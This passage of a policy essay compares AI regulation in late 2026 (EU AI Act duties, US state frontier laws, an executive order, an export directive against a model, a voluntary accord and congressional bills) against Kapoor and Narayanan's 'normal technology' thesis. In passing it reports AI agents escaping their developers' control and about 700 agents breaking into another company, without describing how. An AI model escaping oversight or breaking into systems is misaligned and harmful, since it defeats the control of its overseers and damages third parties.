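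Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change also means that Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners on safety.

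Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and paused some of its training after it had dropped the pledge. So companies do sometimes stop without a rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But fear could also explain these decisions. By August, the developers faced investigations, bad publicity and a government that had already withdrawn one product, all of which raise *L*, the part of the loss that a company has to bear itself. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they acted from conscience or fear. The distinction may not matter for the thesis, because Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that companies are kind, but it does matter for predicting what companies will do when the fear subsides.

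### Disclosure, audit and approval

Laws on AI fall into three kinds. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report information, audit rules require it to submit to outside checks, and pre-market approval bars it from selling a product until an official agrees. Only pre-market approval gives someone outside the company a veto over release, though disclosure rules can still require the developer to do work first.

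| Rule | Kind | Status in December 2026 | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Disclosure and compulsory testing | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models, tests and risk assessment |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | A check against legal requirements, usually by the provider | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing yet |
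| California's frontier law | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report no later than the release |
| New York's frontier law | Disclosure | In force from 1 January 2027 | A safety plan, once in force |
| Illinois's frontier law | Disclosure and audit | Audits from 2028 | No approval |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing | In operation, details secret | Up to 30 days' government access, if the developer agrees |
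| White House accord | Voluntary audit | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Nothing enforceable |
| China's rules for public generative AI | Approval in practice | In force since August 2023 | A security assessment and registration |

China comes closest to pre-market approval. A company there has to register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, which involves a close assessment of political content. The power to block a release does little for safety if officials are checking for something else. China's rules did not stop DeepSeek from publishing R1, the model that refused none of the harmful requests in Cisco's test.

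The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties in the West. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. For models above a threshold, set by default at 10²⁵ computing operations, they must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. No official has to approve the results. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with sales of $20 billion would risk a fine of $600 million. That may be less than it would lose by missing a product cycle, and is far less than it would lose if it were shut out of the European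 market.

The Commission has started gently, with requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office had since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the firms had filed incident reports, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

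By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though a spokesperson said that it had so far only asked for information. Its chances of winning are uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could get round the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Whether the companies are fined may therefore depend on whether a test counts as development or deployment.

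### The brake that Europe postponed

The EU's other duties, which cover high-risk uses, matter more to the original argument because Narayanan and Kapoor cited the AI Act in April 2025 as a regulation that holds back those uses. They include hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and some medical devices. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses this itself.

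None of these duties applied when the essay appeared. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

The high-risk rules have been postponed, so they can't explain any slowness in adoption so far, except where a cautious company prepared early. They haven't been repealed, and older rules still apply, including the medical device regulations and data protection law. Still, the delay counts somewhat against the prediction that the law will tighten as AI enters serious work, because legislators postponed the rules while AI use was growing.

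### State laws, and an American approval with no statute

Three American states have gone further than Congress. In California, the largest developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report dangerous incidents to the state, normally within 15 days and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally, a subject few other laws mention. New York's law is similar. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Illinois will add safety audits in 2028, and California has created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If audits become common, they will catch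 some failures that disclosure misses, though Boeing's inspectors are a warning against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

The US still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) covered the subject in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the final order made testing access optional and shorter. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking skills to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order expressly rules out its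 use to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Unlike the June order, the directive also applied to internal deployment, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

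For a few weeks, the United States had something like pre-market approval for its strongest models, with no statute, published standard or right of appeal designed for it. The process that replaced it is calmer but not much more open. Companies and officials met at the White House in early August to settle how reviews would work, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the rules stayed private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. In September a coalition asked for the rules to be released, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. Some of the tests have to stay secret, but officials could tell developers the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the route of appeal without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

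The accord of 29 September went back to voluntary methods. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed a one-page document promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to appoint the internal team and the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that date.

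Those dates make the accord easier to check than most such promises, but the Seoul commitments had dates too, and Z.ai still had no safety framework long after its deadline. The companies also face antitrust risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination among developers to "pace" AI. Unlike a one-page accord, a statute could protect companies that slow down together.

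### Bills that would let somebody say no

Several drafts in Congress would create the power that the accord leaves out:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
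- Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described it in September.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.
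- Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model.

Anthropic's bill is the most specific about when the government could act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to be near and foreseeable, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No known incident has done harm on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have justified an order only if officials could show that something far worse was about to follow, and the agents' behaviour in May and June would probably not have persuaded a judge of that. The high threshold protects companies from orders like the one against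 Fable 5, but it also makes the power nearly useless for acting on early warnings.

Under most of these bills, a model could go on sale by default, but an official could stop it in an emergency. That resembles American drug law between 1938 and 1962, when a company could start selling a drug unless the FDA objected in time. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop developers until the government had set up a body to supervise them.

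No one can say which of the bills will pass. Democrats won both houses in November, and in an exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Trump prefers self-policing and can veto a bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is rewriting it and may proceed without the other. As introduced, the act would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covers. The revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

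### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against such powers in their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, a few weeks before the government used one. They were replying to Derek Thompson. By their account, Thompson argues that every general-purpose technology brings risks that earlier patterns do not predict, and that AI is worse because its abilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. He concludes that AI is "abnormal" and that this justifies rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

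Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he never says which rules. They offer three marks of an extraordinary intervention, and think that the more of them a measure has, the better its justification must be. It is precautionary, restricting people because of expected harm. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance by emergency declaration or executive order. Applied to the measures of 2026, which came after the essay or which it does not discuss, the marks give roughly this result:

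| Measure | Precautionary | Restricts people other than the wrongdoer | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive against Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Yes | Slightly, since companies may decline | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, but without a general ban | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, above a high threshold | Sometimes | No, and a judge decides |
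| A licence to run hacking tests without safeguards | Partly, since the harm has happened once | No | No, if a legislature passes it |

The test works well on the Fable 5 directive, and Anthropic objected to the directive on much the same grounds. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The marks are less useful for comparing laws. Nearly all safety testing is precautionary, including drug trials, which most people now take for granted and which companies must run before anyone has shown that their products hurt people. The second mark depends on the danger in question, since a developer is directly involved when its own agents break into another company.

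Kapoor and Narayanan draw a historical comparison with the American government's failed attempt to restrict encryption, partly through export controls. Officials opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and protesters printed an algorithm's source code on T-shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a 1995 Senate bill, written after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

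The comparison with encryption looked even stronger in June, when officials again used export controls and ended up cutting off American customers too. One weakness is that encryption mostly protects its users, and its danger was that police could not read criminals' messages, whereas a model that can break into well-protected systems can cause damage directly. Automated tools for finding software flaws, which Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss, are a closer precedent. After a painful start, those tools helped defenders more than attackers.

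"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck because its methods are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. It expects that a government trying to keep AI scarce would need to control downloadable models, then research, and then do the same for the next powerful technology.

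Advocates of licensing answer that there is a bottleneck in advanced chips. *Certified Safe* relies on it, since only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Both sides have a point, because the chips needed to set a new record are scarce while the chips needed to repeat last year's record become cheaper all the time. So control can buy time, and the amount is fairly easy to state. If defenders get a model *D* months before the public does, and a comparable model that anyone can download appears *G* months after the defenders get theirs, then

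head start = min(*D*, *G*),

that is, whichever is smaller. Suppose that *G* is four months. A delay of two months, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, gives defenders the full two months. A two-year ban gives them only four months, unless the government can also suppress the downloadable model, which may come from another country.

This is why Kapoor and Narayanan can consider voluntary tests before release relatively mild and possibly useful while opposing licences. They also call Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, important but insufficient, since schools, small businesses and local hospitals need help as well. The calculation leaves out dangers that a licence might catch inside the company, before defenders or attackers have access to the model. How soon a rival publishes a similar model makes no difference to an accident during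 testing.

Thompson and his critics also agree that developers cannot foresee all of a new model's abilities. Thompson concludes that the model should be held back. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society should prepare for harm from any direction, because officials who look only for known dangers will miss new ones. Which response is better depends mostly on whether people could recover from the unforeseen harm. Resilience makes sense for a wave of break-ins but much less sense for a pandemic, although screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against a pandemic too.

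Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, sides with Narayanan and Kapoor in a review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work. He reads them as saying that laws against catastrophes from far more advanced AI would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets. He likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. That rule is fair for an argument about the next few decades, but it does not settle who should have to prove that a particular model is safe in the near term. Congress moved that burden onto drug companies for their products in 1938. Ohm also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about the few companies and investors who profit from AI.

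The same worry applies to licensing, which can entrench the largest companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions government control over releases partly because only a few developers' models might get through. The smaller laboratories' complaints about secret rules show how this could happen even without a formal licence.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their programme has a weakness, since it needs legislators, agencies and local bodies to cooperate, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. The June order took up some of their ideas. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs, and it told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. But these too came by presidential order, so even the resilience measures bypassed the slow process that Kapoor and Narayanan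 want to repair.

### A different order of events

Congress passed laws requiring tests of steamboats and medicines only after people had died. AI has not followed that order closely. Developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, and in 2023 several of them promised the Biden White House to test before release. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, both before the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators were responding to predicted harms as well as to injuries. They therefore acted sooner than in the earlier cases, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions.

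Chatbots and mental health fit the older pattern much better. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after several families said that a chatbot had contributed to a child's death. The law requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, but it does not require a trial showing that the procedure works.

The early AI laws are also weaker than the older laws eventually became. After 1852, a steamboat owner needed an inspector's approval to carry passengers, whereas an AI developer in California needs to publish a document. The strength of the American response has had little to do with the amount of harm. The government shut down a product used by Anthropic's customers around the world after a demonstration that hurt nobody, while a break-in by about 700 agents led to an unenforceable accord.

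Like the American drug disasters, the accidents of 2026 happened when bills were already drafted, and one of the drafts now in Congress would cover internal use. Asbestos is a less encouraging precedent, because the regulator had the power to ban it but found that power very hard to use.
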